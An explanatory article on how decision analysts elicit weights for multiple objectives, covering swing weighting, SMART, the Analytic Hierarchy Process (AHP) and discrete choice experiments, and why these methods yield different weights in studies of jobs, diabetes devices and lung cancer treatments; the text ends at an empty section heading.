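# Why different ways of asking people for their priorities give different weights, and how to act on the answers

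## What does a weight on an objective mean, and how is it obtained from people's answers?

Many decisions serve several objectives. A family choosing a house cares about price, location and space; a health agency comparing treatments cares about survival, side effects and cost. One option is rarely best on every objective, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for more of another. Decision analysts, who build formal aids for such choices, record the answer as a set of weights, one number per objective. They obtain the weights by asking people questions, a step they call elicitation, and there are many ways to ask. Whichello, Levitan and colleagues (2020), in *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle*, count 23 quantitative methods in research on patients' preferences alone.

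Different methods of asking can produce different weights for the same person, and sometimes a different best option. How to interpret these differences depends first on what the weights mean.

### The additive value model

The usual way to get from weights to a choice is the additive value model. An option x has a level on each of n objectives, x₁ to xₙ. A scoring function vᵢ turns each level into a number between 0, for the worst level among the options, and 1, for the best. The value of the option is the weighted sum of its scores:

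v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

The weights w₁ to wₙ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Together they make up the person's weight vector.

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, works through a house purchase with four objectives. The table below gives the buyer's scores for five houses and, in the top row, her weights, rounded to two decimals.

| House | Cost (0.38) | Closeness to the centre (0.32) | Size (0.19) | Character (0.11) | Value |
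|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.54 |

House 2 wins, although character is the only objective on which it has the top score, and it shares that with House 1.

Adding scores up like this is legitimate only if the buyer's preferences meet a certain condition. For three or more objectives, the condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that the trades a person would accept among some of the objectives don't depend on the levels of the others (Smith and Dyer, 2021, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*). With only two objectives there are no others, so a related condition on trade-offs applies instead. In Smith and Dyer's example, a doctor weighing job offers finds a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles exactly as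 good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor. Under mutual preferential independence, she would accept that exchange whether both jobs were prestigious or both obscure. The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Morton imagines a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but hardly cares about the second once she has the first. He suggests merging the two into one objective, somewhere to exercise.

Analysts usually build the scores one objective at a time, by asking which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best. This method also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one objective must count for the same amount whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer think many practitioners overlook this condition. For example, a person might value a life as its quality, times the square root of its length, times a term for consumption. If asked which quality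 lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives an additive model of the person's choices, but the halfway point in that model is 0.447, so scores built on 0.6 can rank the options wrongly.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. The psychologist Ward Edwards thought it mattered little. In *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making* (1976), he argued that weighted sums very closely approximate far more complicated rules, provided that more of each objective is always better or always worse. He added that the approximation is less satisfactory when someone must pick a single option, because the serious contenders tend to be good on one objective where they are bad on another.

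### Why a weight needs a range

In the additive model, each objective is scored from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. Its weight is therefore the value of moving across that whole range, compared with moving across the ranges of the other objectives. This is narrower than how much somebody cares about the objective. If the range changes, the weight has to change too, even if the person's values stay the same.

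Suppose someone comparing jobs regards $10,000 of yearly salary as worth one hour of daily commuting, at every level of both. The jobs on offer differ by up to $20,000 in salary and up to two hours in commuting. The full improvement in salary is then worth two hours, the same as the full improvement in commuting, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Now the best-paid offers fall away and salaries differ by only $5,000. The full improvement in salary has shrunk to the worth of half an hour, against two hours for commuting. Out of a total of two and a half, that makes 0.2 for salary and 0.8 for commuting. In general, if one unit of objective i is worth kᵢ and its range is Rᵢ units, and value rises in a straight line, then

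wᵢ = kᵢRᵢ / (k₁R₁ + k₂R₂ + … + kₙRₙ)

Keeping the old weights can make the model recommend the wrong job. Suppose job A pays $5,000 more than job B but takes an hour longer to reach, and B has the shortest commute of all. An hour is worth $10,000 to this person, so B is better. The correct weights give B a score of 0.8 and A a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With the old weights of 0.5 and 0.5, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.5, so the model recommends A. Those weights imply that two hours of commuting are worth $5,000, a quarter of the $20,000 they are worth to this person.

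The weights in Morton's house example also depend on the range. If House 1 leaves the market, the highest price falls from £220,000 to £180,000, which halves the value of the cost range, and the most central location disappears too. Recalculating from his numbers for the remaining four houses lowers the weight on cost from 0.38 to 0.26 and raises the weight on size from 0.19 to 0.26. The buyer has not changed her mind, and the four houses keep their order. Some analysts avoid these shifts by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, as Edwards did with the lowest and highest plausible levels. The weights then stay the same when an option drops out, but they still refer to a range.

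This is why Morton calls the question of whether saving money or saving lives is more important ill-formed. People can answer a more specific question, such as how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a certain number of lives. The UK government's guidance for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (last updated in May 2024), makes the same point. A family buying a car may rightly call safety highly important, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tests elicitation methods by whether they give an objective a larger weight when its range is larger. Direct questions about importance failed this test in his experiments.

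### Questions about importance

An analyst can ask people for weights directly, as judgments of importance, or infer them from judgments about which options are equally good. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) draws this distinction. It is more useful for understanding what the weights mean than sorting methods by whether people give a rating, a ranking or a choice, as researchers often do.

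Direct rating is the simplest method. The respondent sees a list of objectives and rates the importance of each, say from 0 to 100. The analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights. Ratings of 80, 70 and 50 add up to 200, so the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In point allocation, the respondent divides a fixed budget, usually 100 points, among the objectives. With 100 points, each objective's points are its weight in percent. Unlike in direct rating, the respondent can give one objective more points only by giving another fewer.

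Edwards wanted a more structured procedure, and his is called SMART (Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique). The respondent first ranks the objectives and gives the least important one 10 points. Starting at 10 instead of 1 allows finer gradations in whole numbers. The respondent then judges how many times more important the next objective is, gives it points to match, and continues up the ranking. Along the way, they check the ratios and revise earlier numbers if needed, so that an objective with 80 points counts four times as much as one with 20. Dividing each objective's points by the total gives its weight. Edwards thought this was better than a direct rating from 0 to 100, though he doubted that the difference mattered much in most cases.

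Versions of SMART differ in whether they ask about importance in the abstract. Edwards had respondents rate "dimensions in importance", but warned that they need careful instruction if the numbers are to match changes in desirability. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes a version in which respondents judge the importance of the changes from worst to best level. Both versions use the same points and arithmetic, but only the second wording is sure to produce a weight in the model's sense.

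The Analytic Hierarchy Process, or AHP, breaks the judgment into pairs. Saaty, in *How To Make A Decision*, who devised the method, illustrates it with a hospital planning care for the terminally ill. For every two objectives the respondent says which is more important and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (equal) through 3 (moderate), 5 (strong) and 7 (very strong) to 9 (extreme). With n objectives there are n(n − 1)/2 such comparisons. The hospital's planners judged benefits to patients 3 times as important as benefits to the institution and 5 times as important as benefits to society, and benefits to the institution 3 times as important as benefits to society. The analyst enters these numbers in a square table, with the reciprocals (1/3, 1/5, 1/3) in the mirror positions and 1s on the diagonal:

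| | Patients | Institution | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Institution | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Society | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights come from the principal eigenvector of this table. If every entry were exactly the ratio of two weights, wᵢ/wⱼ, multiplying the table by the weight vector would give n times that vector, where n is the number of objectives. Real answers are seldom that consistent. Here, the planners' two answers of 3 imply a third of 9, but they said 5. The analyst therefore looks for a vector that the table simply multiplies by a single number, and takes the one for which that number is largest. For three objectives, the weights can be found with a pocket calculator by multiplying the entries in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing each root by the sum of the roots. The roots are 2.47, 1 and 0.41, so the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, which match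 Saaty's up to rounding.

In best-worst scaling, respondents make choices instead of giving numbers. In the version known as type 1, each screen shows a few objectives, and the respondent marks the most important and the least important. A simple score for each objective is the number of times it was marked most important, minus the number of times it was marked least important, divided by the number of times it appeared. An objective that appeared ten times and was marked most important six times and least important once scores 0.5. These scores run from −1 to 1, so they are not yet weights. To get weights, analysts commonly fit a statistical model of the choices and normalize its estimates to sum to 1. Gonzalez (2019), in *A Guide to Measuring and Interpreting Attribute Importance*, warns that measures of importance vary with how the analyst normalizes them, as well as with the elicitation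 method and the context of the questions.

### Questions about improvements and whole options

Swing weighting includes each objective's range in the question. In Morton's version, a buyer is stuck with a house that is worst on every objective. It costs £220,000, lies in the outermost zone, has no character and measures 500 square feet. A fairy godmother can cut the price to £120,000, move the house to the centre, give it character or enlarge it to 700 square feet, but she isn't sure how many wishes she can grant, so she asks the buyer to rank them. The buyer's order is cost, closeness, size, character. The first wish gets 100 points, and the buyer scores the others by how much she wants them relative to the first, giving them 85, 50 and 30. The four scores sum to 265, and dividing each by that total gives the weights in the table of houses.

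The trade-off method dispenses with points. The analyst describes two hypothetical options that differ on two objectives only, and the respondent adjusts one of them until both are equally good. In Morton's example one house is cheap and small (£120,000, 500 square feet) and the other expensive and large (£220,000, 700 square feet). The buyer prefers the cheap one, so the analyst raises its price until she no longer minds which she gets. Say that happens at £180,000, a price with a score of 0.5. The two houses now have equal value:

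w(cost) × 0.5 + w(size) × 0 = w(cost) × 0 + w(size) × 1

so size has half the weight of cost. For n objectives the analyst needs n − 1 such equations, and the rule that weights sum to 1 supplies the last. The result depends on the scores being right in the middle of the range, and not only at its ends. Had the buyer's score for cost fallen in a straight line, £180,000 would have scored 0.4, and the same answer would have given size a relative weight of 0.4. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that of the methods they compared, this is the only one whose weights depend on the shape of the scoring function.

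Edwards disliked this style of questioning. In his experience, judgments about hypothetical options were unreliable, and they bored busy decision makers into rejecting the exercise or accepting whatever answer the sequence of questions suggested. His complaint has some merit. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 35 of 373 people adjusted an option all the way to the bottom of the range, which amounts to giving the objective no weight. But an easier question about importance is a poor substitute if the respondent has no range in mind. Swing weighting is a reasonable compromise because the range is explicit and nobody has to find a point of exact indifference.

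A discrete choice experiment is the method most like an ordinary decision. The respondent sees two or more complete options side by side, each described by its levels on all the objectives, and picks one. The analyst varies the levels from question to question according to a statistical design. Participants typically answer 8 to 16 questions, according to *discrete choice experiments*, an introduction from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Types 2 and 3 of best-worst scaling are similar. In type 2 the respondent picks the best and worst features of a single option, and in type 3 the best and worst of several whole options.

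Getting weights out of such choices takes a statistical model. The common one, the conditional logit, assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher value but sometimes don't, and more often don't when the values are close. If option a has total value Vₐ and option b has V_b, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = exp(Vₐ) / (exp(Vₐ) + exp(V_b))

Each total is the sum of the levels, each multiplied by a coefficient, and a computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose that for the job seeker they are 0.1 for every $1,000 of salary and −1 for every hour of commuting. A job that pays $15,000 more and adds an hour of commuting is then ahead by 0.5, and the model predicts that people choose it about 62% of the time. The ratio of the coefficients gives the rate of exchange, $10,000 an hour. *Using discrete choice experiment to investigate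 public preferences for osteoporosis community-level management*, a 2025 study from China, calculates weights from the coefficients by dividing the difference in value between each objective's best and worst levels by the sum of these differences. If salary ranges over $20,000 and commuting over two hours, both differences are 2, so each weight is 0.5. If salary ranges over only $5,000, the differences are 0.5 and 2, so the weights are 0.2 for salary and 0.8 for commuting.

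Sixteen choices are rarely enough to estimate one person's coefficients precisely, so analysts pool the answers of many people. The plain conditional logit assumes that everyone has the same coefficients. The tutorial *What Can Discrete-Choice Experiments Tell Us about Patient Preferences?* also covers two extensions that relax this assumption. The mixed logit lets coefficients vary from person to person, and latent-class analysis sorts respondents into groups with similar coefficients. The weights in a published choice experiment therefore usually describe a population, unlike swing weights, which describe the person who gave them.

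### Weights from a ranking alone

Sometimes people will say only which objective comes first, second and so on. A formula can then supply the numbers. The best known gives rank order centroid weights: with n objectives, the one in place i gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For four ranked objectives, the weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. They are the average of all weight vectors consistent with the ranking, counted equally. The four extreme cases are a weight of 1 on the first objective, 1/2 on each of the first two, 1/3 on each of the first three, and 1/4 on each of the four. Averaging these four vectors gives the weights above.

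Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, found centroid weights more accurate than the other ranking formulas they evaluated. But averaging the permitted vectors makes sense only if they are all equally likely, and people's weights tend to be less lopsided than that implies. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in real applications. The centroid did relatively poorly, and the much older rank sum formula, which gives four objectives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, did better. For Morton's buyer, replacing her own weights with centroid weights puts House 3 ahead of House 2 by 0.64 to 0.61, whereas rank sum weights keep House 2 ahead by 0.64 to 0.58.

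### Why the methods should agree

Suppose now that the buyer's weights are stable, that her scores are right, that she answers without error, and that every question refers to the same four ranges. Her answers would look different from one method to the next:

| Method | Cost | Closeness | Size | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point allocation | 38 | 32 | 19 | 11 |
| SMART | 33 | 28 | 17 | 10 |
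| Swing weighting | 100 | 85 | 50 | 30 |
| AHP, cost compared with each | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Trade-off, cost score at indifference | – | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Apart from rounding, every row contains the same information. The points in the first three rows are the same weights multiplied by three different constants, and dividing by the total removes the constant. The AHP answers are ratios of these weights, and the trade-off answers are the reciprocals of those ratios. In a choice experiment, she would always pick the option with the larger weighted sum. The basic hypothesis of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's comparison was therefore that the methods would give equal weights.

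A few methods fall short of this even with a perfect respondent. The AHP scale normally has only whole numbers, so the buyer cannot say that cost matters 1.2 times as much as closeness. Error-free answers in type 1 best-worst scaling reveal only the order of the objectives, not the distances between them. A choice between two options shows only which has the larger total, so a limited number of perfect choices narrows the range of possible weights without determining them exactly.

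None of these limits would produce gaps like the one in the 2026 study *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*. Fetal safety received under 16% of the total importance when physicians rated seven objectives directly, and 71% when the researchers inferred the weights from choices.

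## How much do the weights differ from one method to another?

Researchers have been trying several elicitation methods on the same people since at least the early 1980s. How much disagreement they find depends on what they compare, because the order of the objectives and the best option can each change without the other. Both happen to Morton's house buyer. Centroid weights keep her four objectives in order but put House 3 ahead of House 2. Equal weights remove the order, but House 2 still scores highest, with 0.72 to House 1's 0.67.

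### Early experiments

Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, asked 70 people to evaluate hypothetical college applicants. The applicants differed in verbal and quantitative test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. Each participant answered trade-off questions, made AHP comparisons and divided 100 points among these four objectives. Participants also rated some applicants as a whole, and Schoemaker and Waid used regression to find the weights that best reproduced those ratings. A fifth approach gave every objective the same weight, so it needed no questions. To test the weights, Schoemaker and Waid then asked the participants which applicant was better in each of 20 pairs, and by how much.

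The weights differed systematically between methods. Dividing points gave more even weights than the other methods, and the AHP gave the most uneven ones, according to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, who review the experiment. Yet on average the methods predicted the 20 comparisons about equally well, except for equal weights, which did clearly worse. An applicant with better grades and better test scores ranks higher under almost any weights, so the choice of weights changes the prediction only for close pairs.

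Nine years later, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight objectives for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. They compared SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and "pricing out", in which respondents put a money value on each improvement. They ran three checks:

- Internal consistency: did a person's ranking match their numbers within the same method? The trade-off method did worst.
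- Convergent validity: did different methods give similar weights? Pricing out was the outlier, while SMART and swing weighting agreed best.
- External validity: did the weights resemble those that managers at the Department of Energy had given? Here pricing out did best, and SMART and swing weighting did badly enough for the researchers to doubt their usefulness.

The method that disagreed most with the others gave the weights closest to the managers'. Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right, especially when both ask for points relative to a reference objective and can share the same error. The managers' weights are also a debatable standard, because they too were elicited and the managers may have had different priorities from the 200 participants.

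### Five methods on people's own job choices

Both experiments gave everyone the same problem, which few participants would ever face. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen instead let their 407 participants, mostly students taking part over the internet, set up their own problem. Each named three jobs relevant to their situation, chose two to five objectives and scored the jobs on them. They ranked the objectives by the importance of improving each from its worst level to its best, and then gave weights by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and the AHP, in random order. The methods had about as good a chance of agreeing as they could, because the same person used them all in about half an hour, for the same three jobs, after ranking the objectives.

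About half the participants used the AHP's usual scale from 1 to 9. The others used a "balanced" scale, which keeps the same words but assigns smaller numbers to most of them. For example, "strongly more important" stands for 2.33 instead of 5, though "extremely" still stands for 9.

The table gives two average ratios. The first is the weight of the most important objective divided by the weight of the second most important. The second, called the spread, is the largest weight divided by the smallest. Both averages combine the experiment's separate groups.

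| Method | First weight ÷ second | Spread with five objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Direct rating | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Trade-off method | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| SMART | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| AHP, scale from 1 to 9 | 3.8 | 7.2 |

For someone with two objectives, a ratio of 1.4 means weights of 0.58 and 0.42, while a ratio of 3.8 means 0.79 and 0.21. Direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method gave statistically similar results. Fischer had found in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* that trade-offs give the top objective more weight than ratings or swing weights do. The spreads in the table suggest the same, but Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen could not confirm it.

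One possible explanation for the differences is that people answer from a small set of numbers. In SMART, 44% of participants used only multiples of ten, and in swing weighting 62% did. In direct rating, 35% used only multiples of ten and another 33% used only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Hardly anyone went above 100 in SMART or below 10 in swing weighting. Because people favor round numbers, the ratios between their weights depend on the starting number. SMART starts at 10, and the next round number up is 20, which doubles the weight. Swing weighting starts at 100, and the next one down is 90, a ratio of only 1.1. Someone who thinks one objective matters slightly more than another can therefore give quite different ratios in the two methods without meaning to.

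The two AHP scales are better evidence than the counts of round numbers. People with the balanced scale picked only slightly stronger words, when they should have picked much stronger ones if they had a ratio in mind and looked for the matching number. "Very strongly more important" rose from 13% of answers to 19%, while "strongly" fell from 22% to 18% and "extremely" stayed at 6% or 7%. Participants mostly chose words, and the scale determined the weights those words produced. Changing the numbers behind the words lowered the AHP's average ratio from 3.8 to 2.3, which closes more than half of the gap to direct rating.

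Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also use round numbers to explain why the spread grew with the number of objectives. They suggest that a person who gives two objectives 100 and 80 simply adds a 50 when there is a third. They may be right, but the spread would grow even if the answers were perfectly accurate, because a longer list is more likely to include an objective that barely matters.

### Points and choices in a diabetes survey

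None of those five methods infers weights from choices between whole options, as a discrete choice experiment does. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) compared that method with swing weighting, asking 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about seven features of devices that measure blood glucose. Every participant completed both exercises, in random order. In the choice experiment, they chose between two hypothetical devices 12 times, and each time also said whether they would prefer the chosen device to an ordinary finger-prick test.

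| Objective | Choice experiment | Swing weighting, points | Swing weighting, centroid weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skin irritation | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Finger pricks per day | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Effort | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Alarms | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Glucose information | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The weights in the first column are derived from the published coefficients. In that column, cost has 14.9 times the weight of the least important objective, compared with 1.4 times with swing points. Whichello and colleagues considered the choice experiment the more informative method because of this difference.

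The ratio of 14.9 is sensitive to small errors because its denominator, the weight on how the device displays glucose information, is close to zero. The researchers could not distinguish the coefficients of two of its three levels from zero. Comparing cost with alarms instead gives a ratio of 12. The weights themselves show the disagreement more clearly. Precision gets practically the same weight from both methods, but cost gets three times as much in the choice experiment, so most of the other objectives get less.

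Some of this difference in weights comes from the ranges. In the swing exercise, finger pricks fell from four a day to none. The hypothetical devices in the choice experiment required two at most, since four a day belonged to the ordinary test. The ranges for effort and skin irritation were also narrower, so all three weights should be smaller in the choice experiment. A rough correction assumes that value rises in a straight line and that the full improvement in effort is worth twice the part the devices covered. This lowers the weight on cost from 0.53 to 0.46, still far above 0.17.

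### The effect of averaging over people

Whichello and colleagues checked whether the swing weights were flat because of the way people hand out points. More than 55% of participants had given at least two objectives the same number, so the researchers discarded the points and calculated centroid weights from each person's ranking. The average weights were still nearly flat, ranging from 0.18 to 0.11, and the researchers concluded that flatness is probably a characteristic of swing weighting itself.

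Their check suggests instead that people put different objectives first, which is the only way the averages could be close together. With seven objectives, the centroid formula gives every person the same seven weights: 0.37, 0.23, 0.16, 0.11, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02. For each of the 459 participants, the largest weight was 18 times the smallest. If every objective took every place equally often, all seven averages would be one seventh, or about 0.14, even though nobody's weights were close to equal.

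The average point weights were nearly equal, but the weights of individual participants can't all have been. The point weights on each objective had standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.13 across participants, about the same as for the centroid weights. If everyone had given nearly equal points, the weights would hardly have varied. Each person's seven weights must average one seventh, and the average weight on each objective was also close to one seventh, so this much variation implies that individual point weights were, overall, about as uneven as centroid weights. Some participants may still have given nearly equal weights and others very uneven ones.

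The choice experiment averages in a different order, which widens the gap further. Swing weighting scales each person's weights to sum to 1 and then averages them. The analysis of the choices first estimates average coefficients for the whole group and then calculates weights from those. Imagine two people whose coefficients for the full improvement in each objective are 9 for cost and 1 for precision, and 1 for cost and 3 for precision. Their individual weights on cost are 0.90 and 0.25, which average 0.58. Adding their coefficients first gives 10 for cost and 4 for precision, so the weight on cost is 0.71. People with large coefficients, who feel strongly or choose very consistently, count for more in the second calculation. In the diabetes survey, the standard deviation of the cost coefficients was about as large as their average, so a cost-sensitive minority could have raised cost's weight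 considerably. It is impossible to tell from the group results how much it did.

Even with one method, the way of averaging can matter. In *Measuring patients’ priorities using the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Schmidt, Babac and colleagues (2016) asked 39 people affected by rare diseases which of 13 kinds of information they most wanted on a website. The researchers combined the AHP answers in six ways, averaging either the original comparisons or the finished weights with the geometric mean, the median or the ordinary mean. Medical information came first every time, but self-help ranged from 7th to 13th place. Part of this variation may come from the sample, because 31 people passed the consistency threshold in one main calculation and only 22 in the other.

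Averaging can also hide disagreement between methods. In *Does technique matter* (van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014), 60 students weighted 14 objectives for deciding which health innovations to fund. Each student used a five-point rating scale and, before or after it, one other technique: ranking with point allocation, AHP-style comparisons, best-worst scaling or a rating scale with the objectives sorted into groups. Group averages from the two techniques correlated at 0.71 to 0.97, but the average correlations within individuals were only 0.43 to 0.66. The researchers concluded that the technique hardly matters for group decisions but does matter for individual ones.

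That result is tentative because there were only 15 students per technique. Averaging also cancels random errors, so the higher group correlations don't prove that the methods measure the same thing well. The correlations are still a safer guide than the study's puzzling figure of six to eight places for the difference in an individual's rankings. That figure can't be the average shift per objective, because shuffling 14 objectives at random moves each by only 4.6 places on average.

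### A gap that averaging can't explain

People with lung cancer agree much more about what matters most. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (2024), Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues surveyed 307 patients in Italy and Belgium about five features of treatment. Each patient made 12 choices between two treatments and also completed a swing weighting exercise with points. This time both exercises used the same best and worst levels, apart from small differences in presentation.

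| Objective | Range | Italy, choices | Italy, points | Belgium, choices | Belgium, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival | 10% to 40% | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Risk of extreme tiredness | 60% to 10% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Hair loss | complete to none | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Risk of lasting skin problems | 40% to 10% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| How patients receive the treatment | 24-hour infusion to oral | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

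Survival gets nearly twice the weight in the choices. Disagreement between patients can't account for that. With five objectives, the centroid weight for first place is 0.457, and survival's average centroid weight was 0.43 in Italy and 0.42 in Belgium. Averages that high are possible only if roughly four in five patients or more ranked survival first. The order of averaging isn't the reason either, because Veldwijk and colleagues calculated weights for each patient under both methods before averaging them. (With only 12 choices per patient, the individual estimates from the choice experiment do borrow heavily from the group.)

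Most patients therefore put survival first under both methods, but how far ahead they put it depended on the method. In the Italian results, the other four improvements got on average about half the weight of survival when patients gave points, and about a seventh when they made choices. One possible reason is that giving points to one objective didn't take any away from the others, so patients could be generous to all of them. To test this, the researchers asked 14 of the Italian patients to divide a fixed 100 points instead. Their weights were closer to those from the choices, though 14 people are too few to confirm the explanation.

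### Do the objectives keep their order?

The methods usually agree on the top priorities. Survival and tiredness came first and second in both countries under both methods, and cost and precision came first and second in the diabetes survey when Whichello and colleagues used swing points. The methods differed more on lower priorities. Skin irritation ranked third among the diabetes patients' objectives in the choice experiment but sixth with swing points. For Italian cancer patients, the way of receiving treatment ranked last in the choice experiment but third with swing points.

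Individual people's rankings agreed only moderately between methods. Veldwijk and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.55 between each patient's two rankings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Schmidt and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 to 0.67 between AHP and best-worst rankings. Schmidt's participants could see their own ranking cards during the interview and correct answers that contradicted them, so these correlations may overstate how well the methods agree without the cards.

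These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how consistently people answer when the method stays the same. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) provides that comparison for ten life values, such as benevolence, achievement and power. One group of 101 people ranked the values twice within minutes. A second group of 100 did best-worst scaling twice, and a third group of 148 did each once. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means 80% of the pairs of values are in the same order both times.

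| What participants did | All participants | Same wording both times | Different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking twice | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Best-worst scaling twice | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Answers from the two methods agreed at least as well as answers from repeating the ranking. Most of the apparent disagreement between these methods therefore arises because people's answers vary from one time to the next, especially in the middle of the list. When participants ranked the values a second time, 81% put a different value in sixth place, compared with 54% for first place.

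Changing the wording made the weights differ more than changing the method did, even though both wordings came from the same theory and all participants had seen them side by side at the start. Some participants saw "benevolence" in one task and "helpful, honest, forgiving" in the other. Ranking and best-worst scaling are similar methods, since people judge importance in both, so the result may not carry over to a comparison between assigning points and choosing whole options.

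### Does the best option change?

For a substantial minority of people, changing the method changes which option comes first. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 69% of participants had the same top job under all five methods, and 56% had all three jobs in the same order. Any two methods agreed on the top job for between 75% and 89% of people, depending on the pair. The jobs' scores stayed fixed, so only the weights could change the ranking.

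With just three jobs there was little room for disagreement, and a job that is best on nearly everything wins whatever the weights. When the researchers showed participants each method's final scores for the jobs, without saying which method had produced them, the participants rated all the sets about equally good as reflections of their opinions.

People also give somewhat different weights when they use the same method twice. Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, had people rate objectives twice and applied both sets of weights to simulated options. Both sets gave the same best option 87% of the time when people rated each objective from 0 to 100, and 91% of the time when they gave the most important objective 100 points and rated the others relative to it, much as in swing weighting. The figure was only 75% when they started by giving the least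 important objective 10 points, as in SMART.

In the job experiment, direct rating and swing weighting agreed on the best job for 86% of people, direct rating and SMART for 84%, and swing weighting and SMART for 81%. Switching between these methods therefore changed the best job about as often as repeating one of them might have. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different options and different people, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen didn't repeat any method. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute all of the missing 31% to the methods.

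The choice of scale for the AHP had a more visible effect. Direct rating and the AHP picked the same job for 76% to 82% of people when the AHP used its usual scale, and for 87% or 88% when it used the balanced one. This matters in practice because both methods are popular. Among 19 Italian health-care analyses in the review *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context* (2026), nine used direct rating, six used the AHP, and only one used swing weighting.

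How a method describes the choice can also favour a particular option. *A Comparison of Analytic Hierarchy Process and Conjoint Analysis Methods* (IJzerman, van Til and Bridges, 2012) compared patients' preferences for treatments after a stroke under the AHP and under conjoint analysis, a family of methods that infers weights from judgments of whole options. The AHP overstated patients' preference for surgery. IJzerman and colleagues attributed this mainly to the labels and to how they asked patients to judge the treatments' performance. In the AHP, patients compared abstract headings such as "impact of treatment", whereas the conjoint scenarios described concrete levels. An earlier conference abstract on the same comparison, *Comparison of analytic hierarchy process and conjoint analysis methods* (2010), suggested that structure, framing and labels matter more than the elicitation method.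 This fits what Liang and colleagues later found with life values.

The two sets of weights for the lung cancer patients imply different trade-offs between survival and extreme tiredness. If we take the Italian averages at face value and assume that value rises in a straight line, cutting the risk of extreme tiredness from 60% to 10% is worth giving up about 8 percentage points of five-year survival under the weights from the choices, and about 17 under the weights from the points. Suppose one treatment offers 40% survival with a 60% risk of extreme tiredness, and another offers 28% survival with a 10% risk, and they are otherwise the same. The first treatment scores higher with the weights from the choices, but the second scores higher with the weights from the points.

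## Why does the form of the question change the answer?

The lung cancer patients gave survival nearly twice as much weight when they chose between treatments as when they assigned points. The gap favored survival in both countries, so random error is unlikely to explain it. Psychologists and decision analysts have traced such gaps to several causes, each pushing the weights in a fairly predictable direction. Some affect the numbers people give to objectives, while others arise because choosing an option is a different mental task from adjusting one.

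### Overlooking the range

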